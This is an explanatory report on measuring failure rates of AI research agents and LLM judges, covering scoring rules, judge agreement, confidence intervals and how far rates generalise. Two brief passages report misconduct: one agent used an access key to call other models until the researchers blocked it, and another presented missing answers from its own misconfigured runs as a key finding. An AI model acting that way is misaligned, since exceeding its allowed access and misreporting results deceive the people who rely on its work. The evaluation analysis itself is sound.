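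Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat the precision on their arXiv papers as a lower bound. They also built a smaller set with more complete lists of errors, from 16 AI-written proofs that two or three mathematicians had refereed in detail. Three of the proofs are correct, and the other 13 contain 24 errors. On this set, GPT-5.5, checking by modules, had a recall of 66% and a precision of 77% in a single run.

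The fuller lists probably explain only part of that high precision. GPT-5.5 is also a stronger model than those in SPOT, and the researchers removed many of the doubtful cases by keeping only proofs on which the referees agreed.

### From 6.1% to 83.2%

*To Err Is Human* (December 2025) had people judge its checker's error reports, so it did not need a list of known errors. The checker uses GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty proofs and tables that contradict the text. A second GPT-5 call removes the reports it classifies as false. Team members then examined all 316 reports on 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

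One confirmed mistake was the claim that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices (a matrix counterpart of non-negative numbers) is always positive semidefinite. In another paper, the text gave 500 training steps and a table gave 1,000. The false reports often came from unusual notation or faulty text conversion, as in SPOT. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake.

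At first sight, GPT-5 looks almost 14 times as precise as o3. The scoring rule alone could produce a difference of that size. SPOT lists about 1.1 errors per paper, so a list of the same kind for these 60 papers would have about 66 errors. If the checker still made 316 reports, its precision under SPOT's rule would depend on how many of the 66 it found:

| Listed errors found | Reports that match | Precision under SPOT's rule |
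|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66 | 21% |
| 60% | 39 | 12% |
| 21.1% (o3's recall on SPOT) | 14 | 4% |

People had confirmed 83.2% of the same reports, but their precision on SPOT would be at most 21%. With o3's recall, it would be even lower than o3's. A checker with 6.1% precision on SPOT could therefore still be right most of the time.

The scoring rule could in principle explain the whole gap, but the case studies suggest that o3 also made many more false reports than GPT-5 did. o3's scores imply about 315 reports per run over the 83 papers, of which about 19 matched a listed error. For a true precision of 83.2%, about 243 of the 296 unmatched reports (82%) would have to describe real errors, and the experts in the case studies accepted far fewer than that. If one in ten of the unmatched reports described a real error, o3's precision would be about 15%.

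Several other differences could have contributed to the gap:

- GPT-5 is a newer model than o3, and its reports went through a second check before anyone counted them.
- *To Err Is Human* covers only AI papers, where the researchers were judging work in their own field and the models probably know the literature well.
- The 60 papers came from the roughly 27% in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake. The precision could be different in the others.
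- The people who judged the reports had also built the checker, which may have made them more willing to accept a doubtful report.

The two studies also differ in which errors they count. *To Err Is Human* counts a wrong cross-reference as a mistake, while the errors in SPOT led to a correction or a retraction. The human reviewers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning they could change a result or seriously mislead a reader. Precision for substantive mistakes alone was 27% (86 of 316). An author correcting a draft would probably want to know about the minor ones too.

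In a separate test by the team, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. At a precision of 83.2%, about 3.9 of those would be real. If the checker also found only 60% of the real mistakes, the true average would be about 6.5. This correction assumes that both rates apply to all 2,500 papers and that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has tested for this checker.

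## How graders and small samples change the numbers

A stricter matching rule can lower a checker's precision several-fold, as it did with SPOT. Failure rates also depend on the grader. *Into the Unknown* reports that 84% of the 135 submissions failed the integrity check. Enough is known about the judge to estimate how much of that rate comes from the grading.

### Repeated gradings of the same submission

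Lee and colleagues had two LLM judges, GPT-6 Astra in Codex (the official judge) and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, grade the same 52 submissions four times each. The table shows how often all four gradings agreed.

| Decision | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade of the submission | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Passes the integrity check | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Passes both integrity and completeness | 100% | 78.8% |
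| Rating on one integrity condition | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Rating on one condition about deliverables or science | 89.7% | 94.9% |

Opus 5.5 was more consistent on single conditions but less consistent on whole submissions. A different answer on one condition changes the verdict only when the submission meets all the others, and Opus 5.5's answers seem to have varied more often in those cases.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in the third row because it never passed any of the 52 submissions on both checks. A judge that failed every submission without reading it would score 100% in every row.

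The published results use the majority vote of GPT-6 Astra's four gradings on each condition, and a 2–2 tie counts as a failure. Suppose a submission clearly meets every condition except one, which the judge passes half the time. The submission has a 31% chance of passing (5/16), but would have a 69% chance (11/16) if ties counted as passes. With three such conditions, its chance would be 3% if ties counted as failures and 32% if they counted as passes.

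Voting on each condition separately can also pass a submission that failed all four gradings. If each grading fails a different condition, every condition still passes in at least three of the four.

The voting rule hardly changed the overall failure rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found integrity failures in 450 of the 540 individual gradings (83%), compared with 84% of the 135 submissions after the vote. The integrity verdict differed between gradings for only 11 submissions.

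Extra gradings are most useful for borderline cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the majority of three gradings matched the majority of 50 about 90% of the time, and it took 11 gradings to reach 95%. The least stable questions needed 15 gradings to reach 90%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found that voting helped consistently, but less with each added vote. Voting can't correct a judge that misreads the same condition every time.

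### Requiring all conditions or 90% of them

The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed each check under Lee and colleagues' strict rule, which requires a submission to meet every condition, and under their 90% rule.

| Agent | Integrity, all / 90% | Completeness, all / 90% | Sufficiency, all / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
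| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Under the 90% rule, Claude Opus 5.5's integrity pass rate rises from 27% to 60%, matching GPT-5.6 Sol. Each submission has 17 or 18 integrity conditions, so the rule allows one failure. Five of Opus 5.5's submissions therefore probably missed a single condition.

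Across all nine agents, the integrity failure rate falls only from 84% to 77%, because most submissions failed several conditions. So the choice of rule matters much more for the three strongest agents than for the benchmark as a whole.

Both rules treat all failures alike, however serious. The strict rule rejects a submission for one small discrepancy, and the 90% rule could accept a submission whose only failed condition concerned its main result. A grader could avoid both problems by requiring every submission to meet a few specific conditions and allowing some failures among the rest.

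The wording of a condition can also affect the grade. One task originally required a new method to do better on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and two graders could reasonably have disagreed about whether three out of five was enough. After a scientist's review, the task required a substantial speed-up on at least four of the five, with at most half the measurements.

### Agreement with scientists

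Lee and colleagues also compared the judge with the scientists who proposed the tasks. Each scientist read three follow-ups to their own paper, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without knowing which agent wrote which. The scientists answered three questions, and the researchers split the answers into separate points, then checked whether the rubric covered each point and whether the judge agreed with the scientist.

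| Question to the scientist | Points raised | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the submission achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is its quality or impact near that of the original paper? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The judge agreed with the scientists on all 41 points about whether a submission achieved its goal, but less often on points about broader quality. For instance, one scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The judge rated the same discussion substantive because the paper compared its method with several others.

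This comparison includes only points that the scientists raised, so it would not reveal a condition that the judge wrongly failed and no scientist mentioned. The questions covered the goal, the weaknesses and the quality of the science, but not whether the paper matched its logs. The perfect agreement on 41 points is therefore good evidence for the judge's verdicts on the scientific goal, but it doesn't validate the 84% integrity failure rate.

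Perfect agreement is too much to expect on most rubrics, because people also disagree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which grades software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of conditions, and a single LLM judgement agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time.

### A second judge

GPT-6 Astra was the official judge and also the agent with the best integrity results. Because a judge can favour writing that resembles its own, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, another tested agent, regrade 30 of the submissions using the official prompt and rubric. Claude Opus 5, also a tested model, wrote the first drafts of the tasks and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

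The second judge passed 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity, and the official judge passed 6. They agreed on 22. The second judge passed seven that the official judge had failed, and failed one that it had passed. If both judges were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The comparison of single conditions gives stronger evidence that the second judge was more lenient (p = 0.014):

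| Developer of the agents | Submissions | Conditions failed, official judge | Conditions failed, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order. Under the Anthropic judge, the failure rate fell by the most percentage points for Anthropic's agents, which could be a sign of favouritism, but it fell by the largest proportion for OpenAI's agents, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's two agents also had the best results from the program that traces numbers to their sources. That program uses no language model, so their lead is unlikely to come only from GPT-6 Astra favouring its own developer's models.

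The second judge's pass rate can't be applied directly to the whole benchmark, because the sample deliberately included submissions that the official judge had passed. The second judge passed 5 of those 6 submissions and 7 of the 24 that the official judge had failed. If those rates held for each group in the full benchmark, the second judge would pass roughly 51 of the 135 submissions, and the integrity failure rate would be about 62% instead of 84%.

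The 62% is very uncertain because it comes from small groups and the second judge graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. When Lee and colleagues repeated their gradings, a judge based on the same model changed its integrity verdict at least once for 31% of submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not have people settle the conditions on which the judges disagreed, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

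### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

People can check a sample of a judge's decisions to estimate how often it is wrong. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, annotators graded a sample of conditions without seeing the judge's answers. They agreed with 186 of the judge's 198 passing grades (94%), but with only 64 of its 80 failing grades (80%).

The judge failed 80 of the 278 conditions and the annotators failed 76. These totals are close because the judge wrongly passed almost as many conditions as it wrongly failed. But the mistakes do not cancel out when a submission has to meet every condition. The judge wrongly failed 16 of the 202 conditions that the annotators passed, or 8%. At that rate, if mistakes are independent and the submission is graded once, a submission that meets all 17 of its conditions would pass only about 25% of the time (0.921^17).

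*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for correcting a pass rate:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good work that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad work that it fails. If the *ShellBench* counts are representative, sensitivity is 186 ÷ 202, or 92%, and specificity is 64 ÷ 76, or 84%. Correcting for the judge's errors would then lower a reported pass rate of 50% to about 45%.

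The same formula turns a reported pass rate of 10% into about −8%, which is impossible. A judge that passes 16% of bad work should report a pass rate of at least 16%, so a lower rate means the estimated error rates do not fit the new data. Corrected values can also be too high. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 were above 100% because the researchers had estimated the judge's error rates on harder examples.

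A correction therefore needs a sample that resembles the work being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected rates also become unstable when that sample is small. Lee and colleagues' integrity results can't yet be corrected this way because nobody has published a human check of the judge's verdicts on those conditions.

### Confidence intervals for small samples

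A small sample gives an imprecise failure rate even if the grader makes no mistakes. The usual formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this formula works badly with fewer than a few hundred observations. For example, if every attempt fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true failure rate were certain to be 100%.

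The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the probabilities of the possible counts instead. In the test of Sakana's system by Beel and colleagues, experiments never ran for 5 of 12 ideas. Five or more failures would occur about 2.5% of the time if the true failure rate were 15%, and five or fewer would occur about as often if it were 72%, so the exact 95% interval is 15% to 72%.

Wilson's method, which the same paper recommends along with Bayesian intervals, is an approximation that usually gives a slightly narrower range:

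| Result | Observed rate | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's system: ideas whose experiments never ran | 5 of 12 (42%) | 15% to 72% | 19% to 68% |
| MLR-Bench: tasks with fabricated or invalid results | 8 of 10 (80%) | 44% to 97% | 49% to 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra: submissions that passed the integrity check | 11 of 15 (73%) | 45% to 92% | 48% to 89% |
| All agents: submissions that met all three conditions | 0 of 135 (0%) | 0% to 2.7% | 0% to 2.8% |

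The number of attempts matters much more than the choice between these two methods. An evaluator would need about 370 independent attempts to estimate a rate near 42% to within 5 percentage points.

Small samples also make rankings uncertain. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6. If both had the same true pass rate and all attempts were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time.

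### Why 135 submissions are fewer than they seem

No submission in Lee and colleagues' benchmark met all three conditions. If the submissions were independent, the upper limit for the true success rate would be 2.7%. But the benchmark had only 15 tasks, and all nine agents attempted each one. If a task is unusually difficult, or its rubric contains a condition that almost nobody can meet, all nine submissions are likely to fail.

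A standard formula converts related observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective sample size = submissions ÷ (1 + (submissions per task − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if results on the same task are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

| Correlation within a task | Effective sample size | Upper limit for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 2.7% |
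| 0.2 | 52 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 12.8% |
| 1 | 15 | 21.8% |

The data can't show which row is right, because the results include no successes and therefore no variation from which to estimate the correlation. The formula also doesn't account for each agent having made 15 of the submissions, and accounting for that could widen the interval further.

Combining all the agents also makes the benchmark seem more informative about the best one, GPT-6 Astra, than it is. GPT-6 Astra made only 15 attempts, so the upper limit on its success rate is 21.8% even if the tasks are independent. Failures by much weaker agents are poor evidence of how often it would succeed on a new task.

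### Different results from the same agent

An agent can also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 85 tasks in which an agent had an hour to repair or complete scientific simulation code. Among the 14 models with at least three valid attempts at every task, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure in 28.0% of model-task pairs.

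Using the same runs, an evaluator who counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds would therefore report a success rate 28 percentage points higher than one who requires all three to succeed.

Some models were much more likely than others to have mixed results, succeeding on some attempts at a task and failing on others. Gemini had mixed results on 33 of the 85 tasks, Kimi on 29 and OpenAI's Astra on only 8. Astra's overall success rate of 63.1% doesn't show how consistent it was. If it had a 63.1% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have had mixed results on about 59 tasks. It had them on far fewer, so it could solve most of the tasks either almost every time or almost never.

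Consistent results can still be wrong. In one repair task, all three of Astra's attempts changed the same logarithm in the wrong part of the code and left the real defect in place. More attempts would probably have repeated the same error.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, 67.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 64.6% and Astra at 63.1%. Geng and colleagues based Fable's result on one attempt per task and warn against treating this ranking as established. Their intervals for the other models cover only the variation between attempts at the same 85 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample from a larger set, Fable's 57 successes would give a Wilson interval of about 57% to 76%, much wider than its 2.5-point lead over Opus 5.

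The rules for valid attempts also changed some scores. In an earlier test round, DeepSeek V4 Pro used an access key to call other models on 20 tasks, 13 of which it solved. After the researchers blocked this and reran the tasks, its success rate fell from 36.5% to 29.4%. The original solutions were correctly graded as working code, but some were not DeepSeek's own work.

### Errors counted by keyword

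Some evaluators count errors within a run by searching its log for certain words, as Bansal and Balaji (2026) did for part of their count in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*. They gave three models the same 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. An LLM judge found similar success rates: 88.6% for GPT-5.4, 89.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The error counts were very different. The software recorded an explicit error when, for example, a tool crashed or a connection timed out. The researchers counted a reasoning error when the model wrote something like "mistake", "reconsider" or "let me correct".

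| Count | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit errors | about 310 | about 10 | 31 to 1 |
| Reasoning errors found by keyword | 153 | 51 | 3 to 1 |
| All recorded errors | 462 | 61 | 8 to 1 |

Claude made about 30, 8 or 3 times as many errors as GPT-5.4, depending on how errors were defined. It also wrote about twice as much text per task, which gave the keywords used to count errors more chances to appear. Per word, its rate of keyword errors was only about 1.5 times as high.

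The explicit errors are easier to interpret, but they may reflect the harness as much as the model. Claude had almost as many explicit errors as it had tool calls (350 tool calls), while GPT-5.4 had about 10 errors in 301 calls. Much of this gap could come from a mismatch between how Claude used the tools and how the harness expected it to use them.

Keyword matching has a more basic problem as a way to count errors, which is that it finds only those the model noticed and mentioned. A model that never notices its mistakes therefore gets a lower error count than one that openly corrects them. Bansal and Balaji acknowledge that the method may miss reasoning errors that the model doesn't flag. The count is closer to a measure of self-correction, though an unreliable one, because the word "reconsider" can appear where there was no error.

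### What to report with a failure rate

To make a failure rate interpretable, a report needs to give:

- The number of attempts, tasks and systems, with separate counts of excluded and repeated runs and the reasons for them.
- The exact conditions for a pass, and whether an attempt has to meet all of them.
- The judge's model, harness and instructions, the number of gradings and the rule for ties.
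- Any overlap between the judge, the models that wrote the rubric and the systems under test.
- How often people agreed with the judge's passes and with its failures, and what evidence those people saw.
- A confidence interval suited to the sample size, with an explanation of whether it covers new tasks or only new attempts at the same ones.
- How the report combines repeated attempts, for example by averaging them or by keeping the best.

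Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend adding a second judge from another developer, or a check that follows fixed rules. Publishing every grading also helps. They could recalculate the integrity results for each condition only because Lee and colleagues had released all 540 gradings and the agents' files.

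## How far the numbers apply to other tasks, systems and fields

Even a well-documented failure rate describes only one set of attempts, and most readers want to apply it to other work, such as harder tasks, a newer model or laboratory experiments instead of computational ones. Rates can differ widely even within one company. OpenAI's estimates imply that its agents fail at 21% of one kind of research task and 75% of another.

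### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers hand many of their tasks to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish these tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
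|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task affects success even more than its length does. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. The 46% is therefore a poor forecast for either kind of task.

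An overall success rate can also change because the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose agents do only these two kinds of task and keep the same success rate on each. If monitoring makes up 20% of the work, they succeed at 36% of all tasks (0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25%). If it makes up 60%, they succeed at 57%. That gain of about 22 points is nearly as large as the reported rise from 23% to 46%.

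OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise in the success rate. If researchers instead respond to better agents by giving them harder work, the success rate understates the improvement. Sorting tasks by length helps only a little, because two tasks that would each take a person three hours can still differ as much as monitoring and serving code do.

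OpenAI's 46% can't be used to judge whether its agents fail less often than those of its competitor Anthropic, because the two companies measure different things. OpenAI's figure allows no human help and covers only tasks of a certain length that someone thought worth delegating. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the time a person would need and relies partly on ratings that Claude generates.

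### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tests models on work that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the results against the standards for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average.

The models met 65% of the rubric items, but Epoch would hand a task over to a model only at 100%, and a manager would have rejected or revised every output. The failure rate is therefore 35% per rubric item and 100% per task. The 65% may also overstate the models' ability, because they may have met mainly the easier items. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

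In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the amount of text a model may process or write) too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. A failure rate from a coding benchmark therefore probably underestimates how often an agent will fail on a project where it also has to decide what to test and what the results mean.

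### Different systems on the same tasks

An average over several systems may not match any of them. The 84% integrity failure rate in *Into the Unknown* lies between Claude Opus 5.5's 73% and the 100% of six other agents. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) gave 13 models the same 52 problems from real laboratory records, and the models' mean scores ranged from 5.4 to 45.0 out of 100. As an estimate, the average would be far too low for the best model and far too high for the worst.

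A model's score can also depend on how much is spent running it. Wan and Zhu tested 17 combinations of model and reasoning effort, with some models at several levels, and more effort raised the score. Each doubling of the cost tended to add roughly the same number of points. A laboratory that runs the same model on a smaller budget should expect more failures than the published result suggests.

The order of the systems was more stable than their scores. The 17 combinations form 136 pairs, and in 127 of them the combination with the higher mean also outscored the other on more tasks than it trailed on, so its lead did not depend on a few lucky tasks. However, the tasks all came from one benchmark and were built and graded in the same way, so this doesn't show that the order would hold on other benchmarks.

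The ranking of models can change between benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee compares models on an index that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower in software engineering (164 to 167).

The next versions of these models differed much more on Epoch's own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the rubric on average, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. Their scores on Epoch's index, which were roughly tied, would not have predicted this gap. The earlier round covered only five categories of work, so an organisation with a different mix of tasks might find a smaller gap or the opposite order.

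### Experiments in physical laboratories

Most of the failure rates so far come from machine learning. Evidence from other fields is often a selection of successes. OpenAI calls its case studies of GPT-5 in science "curated illustrations" and warns that they don't capture the full range of failures. No one can calculate a failure rate from them because the unsuccessful attempts are missing.

*TwinLab-Bench* tests how well agents design physical experiments without giving them a laboratory. Each task comes from a real laboratory's records, such as a notebook, raw instrument data or a published dataset. Wan and Zhu choose a date in the record and give the agent what the scientists knew at that point. The agent then requests experiments in plain language, within a budget of laboratory days or another limited resource, and writes a report. An LLM judge compares the report with what the laboratory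 later found.

A second agent, called the twin, replaces the laboratory. If the scientists ran the requested experiment, the twin returns their recorded result. Otherwise it runs programs that Wan and Zhu fitted to the laboratory's data, which can estimate results for nearby settings. To test these estimates, the researchers rebuilt the programs without some of the recorded conditions. The median error was 0.74% for omitted conditions that fell between the remaining ones and 2.47% for those outside their range.

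When Wan and Zhu repeated requests that the real laboratories had made, a language model that had seen only the task description gave answers that deviated from the record 41% of the time. The twin, which had access to the records, deviated 2% of the time. An evaluator who used an ordinary language model to simulate the laboratory would therefore often penalize an agent for drawing the right conclusion from a wrong reading.

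Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest mean score, 45.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 40.2. A run scores 0 if it misses full credit on any core item, but a run that gets all the core items right can still lose points elsewhere, so these means are not pass rates. No task can score more than 100, so Opus 5.5 must have scored above zero on at least 21 of the 52 tasks to average 40.2.

Wan and Zhu examined 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored 0 on a task that needed experiments, and assigned each to the error that caused the failure:

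| Cause of the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Accepted an explanation without testing it | 7 |
| Chose a procedure on weak early evidence | 4 |
| Used up a scarce material before testing | 1 |
| Misread the results or reported them wrongly | 4 |

Poor experimental decisions caused 12 of the 16 failures, or 75% (95% confidence interval about 51% to 90%). In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out. It never tested the step in which the scientists transferred one microlitre of sample, and that step delivered only about 70% of the intended amount.

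Ríos-García and colleagues also found untested explanations in about half of their traces. The two studies define this fault differently, so their rates can't be compared, but a scientist in a new field has good reason to look for it.

A low failure rate that depends on many retries doesn't apply to experiments with only one sample. Most machine learning research doesn't use up scarce materials, so when a program crashes, an agent can repair the code and run it again, as Sakana's system does up to four times. If someone dissolves the only sample in the wrong buffer, they can't repeat the experiment.

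Larger budgets rarely prevented the failures in *TwinLab-Bench*. Of 21 failed Opus 5.5 runs analyzed separately, only eight had spent at least 90% of their budget, and doubling the budget turned only two failures into passes.

Better plans would have prevented only some of the failures. Opus 5.5 wrote a plan before each run, and Wan and Zhu compared it with what the agent did. The agent earned 87% of the available points on key decisions that the plan stated in full, 66% when the plan gave only the general principle, and 62% when the plan didn't mention the decision. In 11 cases the agent lost points on a decision it had planned in full. In nine of these, it carried out the decision as planned but then misread its results or made a mistake in the report. A test that grades only research plans would miss such failures and mark down agents that make the right decision later.

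*TwinLab-Bench* leaves out the physical handling of instruments and samples. An agent that runs a robotic laboratory could also fail because of a blocked tube or a contaminated sample, so its failure rate could be higher than on the benchmark. The rate could be lower if people carry out the agent's experiments, because they might notice the faulty microlitre transfer while doing it.

### Protein designs that do not bind

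A low success rate can be acceptable in some fields. In November 2026, OpenAI reported lab tests of proteins that its GPT-6.2 model had designed to attach to particular target molecules. About 11% of the proteins did, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026). Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% applies to GPT-6.2 and those models together.

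Researchers design many proteins because they expect most of them not to bind, and they use the lab test to find the ones that do, so it would be misleading to call the other 89% errors. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would contain at least one binder about 90% of the time (1 − 0.89^20). The real chance would be lower if designs for a difficult target tended to fail together.

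The 11% doesn't measure how often actual errors occur, which would be reports that a design binds when it doesn't, or faulty lab tests that reject good designs. It also isn't comparable to the share of AI-written papers that pass a review, because a failed design takes up one place in a screening experiment, while an unsupported conclusion in a paper may mislead readers for years before anyone tests it.

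### Withdrawn and computer-checked mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. The next day it withdrew three after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts that day and made further corrections later in October, according to The Rundown AI's report, which draws on the company's revision history.

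Very different rates follow from these events, depending on the denominator and the criterion:

- OpenAI withdrew 3 of the 722 manuscripts within a day, or 0.4%.
- It withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 within a day, or 2.4%.
- The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), puts the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000, so it made no reported progress on about 91% of them.

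The 91% is not an error rate, because a model that finds no proof has not necessarily claimed anything false. The 2.4% may include corrections of misprints. The 0.4% is the closest to a rate of fatal errors, but it is a lower bound.

OpenAI can withdraw a manuscript for an error only after a reader notices the error and the authors or the company agree that it is real and too serious for a correction. Suppose readers had examined a tenth of the manuscripts on that first day and found half of the fatal errors in them. Three withdrawals would then correspond to about 60 flawed manuscripts (3 ÷ 0.1 ÷ 0.5), or 8% of the total. These shares are invented, but they show that the true rate could be much higher than the first-day count suggests.

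Counting withdrawals misses real mistakes, such as those OSVerify found in eleven OpenAI preprints. Mathematicians could estimate the rate of fatal errors properly by refereeing a random sample of manuscripts. If they refereed 50 and found fatal errors in five, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%.

Computer-checked proofs remove much of this uncertainty. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. A sign error that breaks the argument would make the check fail. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers still have to estimate an error rate for the other 400 or so papers.

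A checked proof is correct, but the paper around it can still be wrong. The formal statement may differ from the theorem the paper states in words, for example because a definition omits a special case. The paper may also present an old result as new, or include claims that the code doesn't cover. Comparing a formal statement with its description takes much less work than checking a long proof, so experts can concentrate on the parts that could still be wrong.

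Formal checking also shifts failures from the error rate to the count of unsolved problems. If a system discards every proof that Lean rejects, its published proofs have no errors, but the problems it failed to prove remain unsolved. The low error rate helps a mathematician who reads the published proofs, while someone deciding whether to give the system a new problem needs to know what share of problems it solves.

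Experimental fields have no way to check a whole paper as formal proof checking does in mathematics. A program can confirm that a reported accuracy matches the logs, but it can't prove that the dataset was suitable or that the conclusion holds elsewhere. The error rate in formally checked mathematics is therefore almost no guide to how often the same model would be wrong in a machine learning or biology paper.

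### Newer models

A failure rate remains accurate for the system and model tested, but it becomes less useful as better models come out. In Sakana's system with gpt-4o, for example, experiments never ran for 42% of ideas, but few people would use that combination now. Applying OpenAI's March rate to similar tasks in October would have predicted 77 failures in 100 attempts, whereas the October rate implies 54.

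These rates may also be going out of date faster than before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined benchmark tasks was 1.9 times as fast as its historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. At that speed, improvements that used to take a year would take a little over six months. The result covers only one company, and AI may not improve as quickly at research with less clear goals.

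An old failure rate is not always an upper limit, though, because newer models sometimes do no better than older ones, or do worse. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 met a smaller share of the integrity conditions than the older Opus 4.8. On Epoch's work tasks, GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric in October and GPT-6.2 Astra met the same share in November, while Anthropic's best result rose from 65% to 82%. These changes are meaningful only if both rounds used comparable tasks and grading.

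Some parts of an evaluation go out of date sooner than others. The task set can remain useful for years if new models haven't learned the answers. Wan and Zhu tested this by asking models about each task without giving them any tools. Opus 5.5 recalled the published conclusion for none of the 52 tasks, and Fable 5.2 recalled it for one. Evaluators need to repeat this test with each new model, because a later one may have been trained on the benchmark itself.

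Evaluators can also change a task's answer without changing its description. Wan and Zhu altered the hidden cause of a problem in some of their simulated laboratories, so that an agent relying on memory would give the old answer. In eight of the ten cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new cause. This method could keep a task usable after its original answer has leaked, but someone has to construct a realistic alternative each time.

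A task set becomes less informative when models can do most of it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates chart-making in its own work. Replacing easy tasks keeps a test difficult but makes its failure rate hard to compare over time. Suppose a model fails all ten tasks in a set, and its successor passes three. If the evaluator then drops those three, the successor's failure rate on the remaining seven is 100%, although it can do three tasks that the first model could not.

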